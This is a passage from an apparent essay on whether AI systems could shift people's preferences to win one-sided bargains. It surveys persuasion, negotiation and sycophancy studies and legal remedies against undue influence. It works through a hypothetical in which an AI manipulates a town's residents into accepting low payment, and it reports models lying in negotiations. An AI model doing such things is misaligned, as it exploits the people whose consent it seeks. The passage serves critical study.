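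Baseline preferences in a bargain have the same problem. They are a good standard for judging what a stronger party has done to someone since the baseline, but not what happened before it. Meena had already stopped wanting to learn moulding after thirty years at a kiln that never trained women. An assistant that took her present wants as fixed would help her carry bricks more comfortably and never mention moulding. Thirty years earlier, when she still wanted to learn, the same assistant would have looked for a kiln that trained women.

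### No worse than inaction

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal requires agreement among all the preferences a person could come to have, instead of identifying the right ones. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In symbols, *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable reward function *θ*, where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward when *θ* scores every step, π is the policy and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it cannot improve under some of these reward functions without making it worse under others. This objective is ParetoUD in the table.

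The rule allows some influence. A tutor, for example, may change what a pupil cares about if the pupil would favour the lessons both as she is now and as she will be afterwards. Under the rule, every possible version of the person can expect to do at least as well, by her own standards, as she would have expected to if nobody had switched the system on.

The trouble is that each possible version of a person can veto what the system does. The original Bob vetoes all exposure to conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing. The piano pupil gets no lessons, because she hates them before she has had any. An assistant may not persuade Meena to try moulding if her present self would find the persuasion slightly annoying and see no benefit in it.

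The vetoes also multiply as systems become more persuasive, because the rule counts every cognitive state a system could bring about, including those no decent developer would want. Suppose a system could convince a diabetic woman that insulin is poison. If convinced, she would object to reminders to take it, so the rule forbids the system from sending them, even though it has no plan to convince her. A less persuasive system that couldn't convince her would be allowed to send them. The rule could exclude states that only manipulation would produce, but then somebody would have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

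The rule has a further defect in a bargain, because doing nothing corresponds to the disagreement point. A wage of four rupees passes if Meena would otherwise earn nothing, since she would prefer four rupees to none whatever else she came to want. The rule for choosing among the policies that pass doesn't produce a fair division either. It depends only on the human's evaluations, so it would give her all ten rupees that her work is worth. Carroll and colleagues had no reason to worry about this, because the AI in their model wants nothing for itself.

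### Improving the offer or changing the judge

If an AI with aims of its own needed people to agree to something, it could improve its offer until they accepted, or it could change what they wanted until they accepted the offer it had already planned to make. This is an inference from Carroll and colleagues' model, not one of their results.

Suppose an AI wants to use the land around a town for its own project and needs the consent of each of the 1,000 residents every year. It plans to pay each resident 10 units a year, but nobody will accept less than 40. It can pay each resident the extra 30 units, which costs 30,000 units a year, or it can spend 150,000 units on a campaign that makes everyone willing to accept 10.

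As with Bob, influencing people costs less than paying them more only over a long enough period. If the project lasts one year, raising the payment is much cheaper than the campaign. At five years, both cost 150,000 units. At twenty years, the higher payment costs 600,000 units and the campaign still costs 150,000.

The campaign's effect may wear off, as it did with Bob whenever the system stopped. If keeping thresholds low costs another 20 units per resident every year, the AI saves only 10 units per resident a year, and the campaign doesn't pay for itself until the project has lasted fifteen years. If the upkeep is 30 units or more, the campaign never recovers its cost. In general, changing people's thresholds is cheaper than meeting them when *C* < *NT*(*g* − *u*), where *C* is the cost of making the change, *N* is the number of people, *T* is the number of years, *g* is the gap between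 their threshold and the planned offer, and *u* is the yearly upkeep per person.

The formula applies only if the AI can reliably shift people's thresholds, which has to be measured. People must also give their answer after the shift, with nobody checking it against their baseline preferences. If the town's council would accept only terms that residents would have approved of before the campaign, the AI would gain nothing by running it. The risk of discovery also adds to the campaign's expected cost. If there is an even chance that the residents will find out and cancel the project, and the AI would lose 1,000,000 units as a result, the risk adds 500,000 units, which makes twenty years of better payments slightly cheaper than the campaign.

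An AI that simply minimises the resources it uses will choose whichever method needs fewer, however much it has. Great wealth alone would therefore not make it generous, since it could use that wealth either to provide what the residents want or to campaign to change their wants. Wealth would help the residents if the AI also placed some value on leaving their judgement alone, because it could then act on that value using only a small share of its resources.

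The AI could do all this without planning to. If developers rewarded it in training for how often people accepted its proposals and how little it gave them, training would favour whatever raised acceptance without giving people much more. In the 100-unit example, too, the stronger party gained from the weaker one's low expectations whether or not he had caused them on purpose.

Some changes in the judge are unobjectionable. Suppose the residents demand 40 units because they wrongly believe that the project will poison their water. An AI that showed them reliable tests might lower their threshold to 10 and leave them better informed. The formula doesn't distinguish this from a campaign that taught them to stop caring about their water, because both use resources and lower the threshold by 30.

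### Compromise between value systems

The town's residents might also get good terms because they and the AI want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is optimistic about such compromises. It starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of what is possible. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach one is for people to agree partly about what is good and trade or compromise over the rest, but only under the right conditions.

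Suppose humans care mostly about the Earth, and an AI cares mostly about computing power and would be as happy to build it in space. Both can come out ahead by their existing values if each trades away what it values less, as Bill and Jack do when they exchange small objects in Nash's example. The Superhappies' compromise instead brings the parties closer by changing what they value. So people should trust a compromise only if neither side can rewrite the other's values to reach it.

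The essay gives a historical example of values changing under pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation prohibiting plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, and many outsiders will think the change was for the better. But if the pressure produced the disapproval, we can't use the disapproval to show that the pressure was fair. Williams gave much the same argument about rulers and their subjects.

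MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that present agreement may not last. Today, people who think pleasure is what matters and people who think getting what one wants is what matters both favour good health. With much more powerful technology, their ideals would diverge. A life designed purely for pleasure might turn into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would make the person living it very easy to bargain with.

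Groups that suffered discrimination made progress partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that this will not help digital minds designed never to complain about their servitude. It wouldn't help humans either if a stronger party had changed them so that they liked their terms. From outside, they would look like people who had been treated well, so others might not find out that the compromise had gone wrong.

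The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), emphasises how the powerful treat those who do not share their values. He thinks decent treatment includes responding to what they want and respecting their boundaries. This is an attractive standard for an AI that could otherwise ignore us, but the AI has to respond to the right preferences. The Superhappies respond to other species' wishes with great care, and still propose to rewrite them. Carroll and colleagues note that a system straightforwardly optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Respect for boundaries helps here if a person's values lie inside the boundary, though it must still leave room for ordinary argument and teaching.

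### If some influence is unavoidable

Nora Ammann uses the term *problem of legitimate value change* for the task of deciding which changes to allow. Human values are malleable, so an AI system would do harm if it froze them or changed them in the wrong way. Carroll and colleagues cite her work and describe the question as still open.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid the problem by leaving people's preferences alone. People have preferences at several levels, from passing urges and practical goals to their sense of who they are and their most general values, and these can conflict. Preferences also change with age, hunger and scarcity, and measuring them can alter them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when a doctor tells them how many patients survive than when the doctor tells them how many die, even though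 the odds are the same. An AI has to ask people somehow to learn what they prefer, and any way of asking may affect the answer.

A rule that compares a policy with inaction is hard to apply when it is unclear what inaction would be. Carroll and colleagues admit this difficulty and conclude that developers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hardest to define. A strong party can also make people more likely to agree by asking when they are short of money, or by describing the offer in the most flattering of several accurate ways. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, especially if they were unsure at the start. So a resident who hesitantly accepts 10 units this year may accept more willingly next year, even if the AI does nothing further to persuade her.

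Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a problem of governing how preferences change. In their view, the changes should be coherent and grounded in good evidence, and people should endorse them on reflection. The changes should also leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain, and stay within limits that protect them from manipulation.

These requirements are sensible, but some are easier to meet than they look. The altered humans in Yudkowsky's story would have coherent values and endorse them on reflection. If the AI had changed the residents thoroughly enough, they would endorse their new thresholds too. In such cases, we would have to rely mostly on the limits on manipulation. To apply those limits, we need to know which influences count as manipulation, and we can't learn that from whether the population is satisfied.

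Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as a control problem, in which the system's actions and the design of the interaction steer both the world and the people in it. That may be reasonable for a tutor or a health assistant that gains nothing from one answer over another. But an AI that needed the town's consent would be steering the same preferences the townspeople were supposed to use to judge its offer, so somebody with no stake in the project would have to decide whether it had stayed within the limits on that steering.

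## How far can AI systems now shift what people accept?

An AI that wanted a town's land could save money by influencing the residents to accept a lower payment, but only if it could do this reliably. Researchers ran many experiments on AI influence in 2025 and 2026, but most measured something slightly different from this ability.

Suppose the AI talks to one resident before she answers its offer of 10 units. She might come to believe that the project won't harm the water. She might sign, whether or not she believes anything new. She might feel more satisfied with 10 units than she would have before. Or she might stop caring what happens to the land, and still not care a year later. Any of these could help the AI, but they call for different remedies. A water test can correct a false belief, and a chance to reconsider can undo a hasty signature. If her wants have changed permanently, neither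 will help, because she no longer sees anything to correct.

### Changed beliefs

The best evidence concerns political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems and human persuaders on 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to the control group, the persuading AIs moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

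| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second round, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The extra preparation didn't help them by a statistically significant amount.

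Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from. A shift of 13 points therefore doesn't mean 13% of people changed sides.

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very closely, and their truth mattered much less. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of making things up. A resident might have time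 to check one claim about groundwater before signing, but could not check 37 in a quarter of an hour.

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already pointed to the same explanation. To find out what makes a model persuasive, it had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Models simply told to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%.

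Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% when it didn't.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the models persuaded people by misleading them. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying so much. An AI that stuck to the truth might therefore persuade nearly as well, if it could find enough true things to say. A resident persuaded by true claims would have much less to complain about.

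These effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from the policy experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

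Research on manipulation in particular offers less evidence on how long the effects last. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people had conversations about topics such as whether AI can provide emotional support, and their beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction. Because that figure ignores direction, we can't compare it with the 13 points above. Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, and the paper leaves open whether the change was "durable attitude revision or transient compliance".

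*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests how well a model manipulates people separately from how likely it is to try, and measures what people think separately from what they do. It counts a person's belief as flipped if she starts on one side of the midpoint of a 100-point scale and ends on the side the model was promoting. It counts the belief as strengthened if she was neutral or already on that side and moved further toward it. But "belief change" here includes changes in preference. A resident who decided that the water was safe could get the same score as one who stopped caring whether it was, although only the first would change her mind again if a test found poison.

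### Changed choices

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured persuasion by what people donated rather than by their opinions about policy. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, some chatted with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and a control group had a neutral chat with an AI. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another pound, and neither kind of persuasion had a detectable effect on what they gave.

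In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue. They marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so there was no reason to expect a sponsored book to suit a reader better than any other. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot working for the seller was instructed to persuade people to choose one, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias.

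Disclosing the promotion made little difference. When the researchers warned people about it and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from the rate without disclosure could be due to chance. When they told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%. Most of the influence remained after disclosure, so it doesn't seem to be covert in Colburn's sense. But many people may not have taken in the warning, since they still did badly at identifying the promoted books.

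Everyone could then keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, told people which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. This is close to Williams's test of whether people still accept something after learning what led them to accept it. In the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

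Only about a third of people had initially kept their book, so a fall of 5 percentage points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds on balance, though Salvi and colleagues rightly emphasize that most still kept it. Keeping the book also doesn't show that the chatbot had given anyone a new want, since a reader who would have enjoyed any of fifty thrillers may be happy with the one a chatbot picks for her, and loses little by its choice.

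### Bargaining with an AI

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business-school students negotiate against OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the student was selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it, so a better price for one side was a worse price for the other. The researchers measured how much each side gained compared with having no deal. In the 68 sessions they analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the total gain and the students 39.7%.

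In the other exercise, the students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them. The students took 53.8%, a lead that could easily be due to chance, and they had just received extra coaching for this kind of negotiation. In the property exercise, the students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's lead may have come from being the buyer. Stronger models have appeared since, though.

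The exercise fixed how much each outcome was worth to the students, so GPT-5 can't have won its extra share by changing what they wanted. It could change only what they thought they could get. In real life, a seller might also come to believe that her house was worth less to her, or that she had never much liked it, but results of this kind can't show how often that happens.

Zhu and colleagues also had AI models negotiate with one another and used other models to judge how often they lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 23.3% when several terms were open and 50.4% when only price was. The researchers suggest that bargaining over price alone relies on claims that are hard to check, such as those about costs, urgency and rival offers. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share. A false claim about rival offers can lead a person to accept less without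 changing what she wants, so lying may be a more immediate danger to a weak party than preference shaping.

### Changed satisfaction

People can also get a worse deal and be just as pleased with it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then their agents negotiated with one another, without further instructions, over items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

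The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. When the same item sold through Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a substantial difference in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

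The participants then rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results from the Opus run higher and 11 ranked those from the Haiku run higher.

This looks like an unnoticed disadvantage rather than an adapted preference. The market lasted a week, and nothing suggests that anyone came to want less money for a bicycle. A seller who learned that her bicycle could have sold for $65 instead of $38 would presumably have preferred the $65. A person could even have sensibly ranked the weaker agent's run higher, because the runs produced different purchases and sales, and she might care more about getting something she liked than about a few dollars.

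The study was also a pilot, and its volunteers worked for the company that made the agents. The 17 to 11 split could easily be due to chance, but we might also see it if people moderately preferred the better agent. An average near 4 doesn't show that people thought every deal was fair, since ratings above the midpoint can cancel out ratings below it. Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect a difference of this size. Sen makes a similar complaint about satisfaction, but for a different reason.

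Satisfaction can be misleading when an AI flatters people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to try to repair it than people who talked to a less flattering one. One possible reason is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet people trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

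In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three.

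Users often asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should say to a partner, and Claude sometimes declared the partner "toxic" or wrote the whole message. Some users sent the message and regretted it, complaining that "it wasn't me". These cases matter for consent because they show that a person can hand over a decision without anyone pressuring her. If the same AI later had a stake in her decision, it would already have her trust.

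Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because users who still believe something false have no reason to complain about it. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values.

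This kind of feedback could teach a system to influence people, as in Carroll and colleagues' model, but it may not have done so here. The researchers tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the risky replies. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a single conversation seldom shows what a person values or what she did next. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed.

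### Changed wants

The closest thing to a measured change in what people want comes from a study of emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, people rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred the AI beforehand. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had preferred a human.

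The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people told to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for talking to AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people who discussed impersonal topics. ChatGPT had no special instructions to offer emotional support or to make people want more of it.

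This is better evidence of changed wants than the persuasion studies, since it concerns what people would choose for themselves and nobody was arguing for either answer. The change may still be mostly learning. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it a good listener has learned something, like Elster's city-dweller who tries living in the country. Under Elster's criterion, researchers could test this by taking the chatbot away for several months. If people soon preferred humans again, the change would look more like adaptation to what was available. If the new preference lasted, they might have learned something or got out of the habit of confiding in friends.

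People may also come to depend on an AI without wanting it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their positive and negative attitudes towards AI both weakened. In the later part of the study, they also reported less motivation to use it. The change is small and could have many causes. But if it is real, it resembles Parfit's imposed addiction more than the contentment Sen described, because going without AI becomes harder even though AI becomes no more attractive. Such dependence would worsen people's disagreement point in any later bargain with the supplier.

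### From an e-book to a town's land

The studies differ in which effect they measured and in how long they followed it.

| Study | Effect measured | Latest measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Beliefs | One month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Beliefs, and choices about donations | Five to ten months later for beliefs, about four and a half for donations |
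| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Beliefs | Straight after the conversation |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Beliefs or preferences together, and choices separately | After the model's attempt to influence them |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choices, and satisfaction | After the researchers had explained the experiment |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choices, as terms agreed | At the end of the negotiation |
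| Anthropic | Satisfaction with terms that agents agreed | After the trading |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Satisfaction, and intended choices | After the conversation |
| Sharma and colleagues | Satisfaction, with some signs of changed beliefs and choices | Within the conversation or its rating |
| Shi and colleagues | Wants, as preferences about whom to talk to | Over 28 days in the longest study |
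| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | Dependence and attitudes, which may or may not reflect wants | More than a year after the start |

In the feared case, one party to a bargain changes what the other wants, the change lasts, and the bargain concerns something as important as the other party's land. None of these studies comes close to combining all three conditions. GPT-5 bargained for its own side, but the exercise had fixed the payoffs. ChatGPT's users came to want more of a product whose maker may profit from the change, but they weren't negotiating with the maker. The conversations with Claude included some very serious matters, but the researchers couldn't track the users afterwards.

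An experiment could come closer to testing this without putting anyone's land at risk. Researchers could ask people for the lowest offer they would accept, as Herz and Taubinsky did. They would ask before and after each person talked to an AI that would keep whatever that person gave up, and again some months later. They would also have to ask what people believed about the game and their alternatives, since a lower figure might come from a false belief rather than a change in what they want. The result might still not carry over to larger stakes, because people who would let a chatbot choose their e-book might get advice before selling a house.

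The evidence on persuasion also comes mostly from single conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow, which matters because many people already talk to the same AI every day. But the Hackenburg study paid its participants, and an AI might struggle to get fifteen minutes of attention from a resident who didn't want to discuss the project.

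The effects fade quickly, but an AI can repeat a text conversation at very little cost. If an annual chat could keep the residents' thresholds low for 1 unit each instead of 20, the campaign in the town example would pay for itself in just over five years instead of fifteen. No experiment has shown that a chat could do this, and the original campaign would still have to lower the thresholds first.

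Whether persuasion fades also matters less when people can't take back what they agreed to. By the time the researchers offered a second pound, Claude's effect on giving was no longer detectable, but Save the Children still had the money donated from the first. If an AI asked the residents to sell their land outright, instead of renewing their consent every year, its effect on them would only need to last until they signed.

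## What would make a weak party's agreement trustworthy?

If an AI wants to buy a town's land outright, protecting the residents means acting before they sign or giving them a way to undo the sale. Lawyers have dealt with smaller versions of this problem for centuries, and some of their remedies might carry over.

Meena and the town can serve as test cases. Meena is content with four rupees a day for work worth ten to the kiln owner. The town's 1,000 residents would at first have refused anything below 40 units a year, but after months of talking to the AI that wants their land, they will now take 10.

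### Undue influence

When a court suspects *undue influence*, it looks at how someone came to agree as well as what she agreed to. The modern English rules come from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wrote that a court will not let a deal stand if someone used unacceptable means to produce the other party's intention to enter it. This rule is close to Williams's test of whether power has produced acceptance.

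A wife who says that her husband abused his influence normally has to prove it. But he must produce evidence that he treated her fairly if she can show both that she relied on him in financial matters or was under his influence, and that the deal calls for an explanation. Without the second condition, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The worse the deal is for the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation must be.

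These rules would fit the town quite well. If the residents take the AI's advice about their health and savings, they have placed trust in it, and their acceptance of a price of 10 after they used to refuse 39 needs an explanation. The AI's owner might have a good one, such as reliable tests that corrected a false fear about the water.

The rules fit Meena's case badly. She could perhaps show that the owner had power over her, since Lord Nicholls also mentions dependence and vulnerability. But the owner can easily explain that she took four rupees because she had to eat. She was content because the moulding jobs were closed to her, and he could keep them closed without betraying her trust.

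In both cases somebody also has to complain. Most of the wives in the English appeals raised undue influence when a bank tried to take the house, but a resident who now thinks 10 units is plenty has no reason to sue.

The stronger party can answer the suspicion by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. Under the English rules, a solicitor should see the wife without her husband, explain that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers. The wives' lawyers argued that this advice was often perfunctory and that the whole system was a charade. Even good advice mainly helps a person understand the deal, and Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can understand it fully and still be acting under another's influence. Lord Bingham expected the required steps to remove nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had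 coerced her.

Meena already understands her wage, so an adviser could tell her little about it. The residents might learn more from one, particularly if they had heard only the AI's side. But if the AI had changed how much they cared about the land, they could agree with all of the advice and still sign.

The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to refuse to act unless satisfied that the client was free from improper influence. The House of Lords rejected this as a general rule, partly because solicitors are poorly equipped to find this out. It also held that a wife may make a financially unwise deal for her own reasons, and that a solicitor should refuse to act only if she is obviously being grievously wronged. Advisers can therefore question a client's agreement but can seldom override it.

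The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) later addressed what should trigger these steps. A couple had taken out a joint loan of £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it was meant to pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts considered the loan as a whole and treated it as ordinary joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held that a bank must follow the protective steps whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan pays off one partner's debts. It preferred a clear rule that a lender can apply just by reading the proposed loan.

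A similar rule could require independent advice whenever the party that wants residents' land also runs the AI assistant they use. A clerk could apply the rule without knowing the residents' state of mind, and nobody would have to complain first.

### Unconscionable bargains

Courts can also refuse to uphold an *unconscionable* bargain, roughly one in which a strong party exploits someone's weakness to get very one-sided terms. In Fry v Lane (1888), an English judge set aside sales in which two poor men, without independent advice, had given up a future inheritance for far too little. Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co. (1965) concerned an American shop whose contracts let it repossess everything a customer had bought if she fell behind on her payments. The appeals court held that courts need not enforce terms that unreasonably favour one side if the other had no meaningful choice.

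This suits Meena better, because she wouldn't have to show that the owner had influenced her mind. But a judge has to decide what would count as too little, and will probably look at the market. If every kiln in the district pays women four rupees, four will seem normal. Wertheimer's competitive-price test had the same weakness. The usual remedies are also a problem, since Meena gains nothing if the judge cancels her job.

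The residents may not look weak, since they could be healthy, educated and fairly well off. A judge would have to accept that months of conversation with a very persuasive AI put them at a disadvantage comparable to poverty or ignorance. That is a plausible extension, but it would probably need evidence of what the AI did to them, and the AI's owner would hold most of that evidence.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

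Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including manipulation that meets four conditions. Somebody must market or use the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

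Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it better ratings from people during training. The AI Act's ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which matters because labels did little to protect the e-book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The guidelines are not binding, and in January 2026 they still needed formal approval, according to *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) by the Belgian law firm Simont Braun.

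The harm condition would be the hardest to apply in the town. Each resident now receives 10 units for something she used to value at 40. She loses 30 units a year by her old preferences but nothing by her new ones, and she will tell an inspector that she loses nothing. The European Commission's guidelines list mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, so a change in what she wants would have to count as one of these. An inspector could point to the number of people affected and to how hard a sale is to reverse, both of which are relevant under the guidelines.

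The AI's owner would reply that the AI only persuaded people. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The owner would have a fairly good defence if the AI relied on accurate claims, although European courts have held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly.

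Article 5 also forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, including extreme poverty. Suppose Meena's owner bought an AI system that worked out which women would carry bricks for the lowest pay. This resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which an AI system charges people on low incomes more for insurance. But the ban applies only if the system distorts what a person does, and Meena would have taken four rupees anyway, so the owner can profit from her adaptation without distorting her behaviour.

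Bans that don't depend on anyone's state of mind are easier to enforce. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a ban the EU added in July 2026 on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An inspector can test whether a system produces such images, but proving manipulation requires showing what people would have decided without it.

In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would drop the requirement of significant harm for online trade. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), traders could not run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine some offenders up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. Because the Act is a law for consumers, residents who sell something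 to a company may not benefit.

### What they wanted beforehand

These laws depend on what the stronger party did. An alternative is to judge the deal by *baseline preferences*, in this case what people wanted before the stronger party had any contact with them. Before the AI speaks to anyone, the town's council could ask each resident for the least she would accept and seal the answers. Any later deal would have to pay at least that much. Even if the AI then talked the residents down from 40 units to 10, it would still owe them 40, so it would save nothing by persuading them.

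The council would have to ask in time, which may be impossible if most residents have used the AI every day for years. It would also have to discourage exaggeration, because a resident who knows that her answer sets her price might write down 80. Economists sometimes deal with this by drawing a price at random and buying at that price from everyone who asked for less. A person who exaggerates then risks missing a price she would have gladly accepted. The council could try this on a small field, but an AI is unlikely to accept a random price for the whole project.

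A baseline also preserves mistaken beliefs. Suppose that 12 of the 40 units reflect a resident's false belief that the project will poison the water. If she knew the truth and nobody had otherwise influenced her, she would accept as little as 28. If the AI offers 35, a council that uses the baseline will block a deal that would leave her 7 units better off. If the council uses her current threshold instead, it will approve an offer of 10, which would leave her 18 units worse off.

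Meena's case shows a deeper problem. Suppose an AI company buys the kiln and records what each carrier wants before telling her anything. Meena says that four rupees is enough. The company can then go on paying her four and truthfully say that it did not influence her.

Moving the baseline back thirty years would set it at a time when Meena was young and wanted to learn moulding. But nobody wrote down what she wanted then, and at fifty she may have good reasons to want something else. Holding her to her earlier wants would be a form of lock-in. No baseline date would exclude her adaptation and still keep what she has learned, because she was adapting and learning at the same time.

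### What they would want with better information

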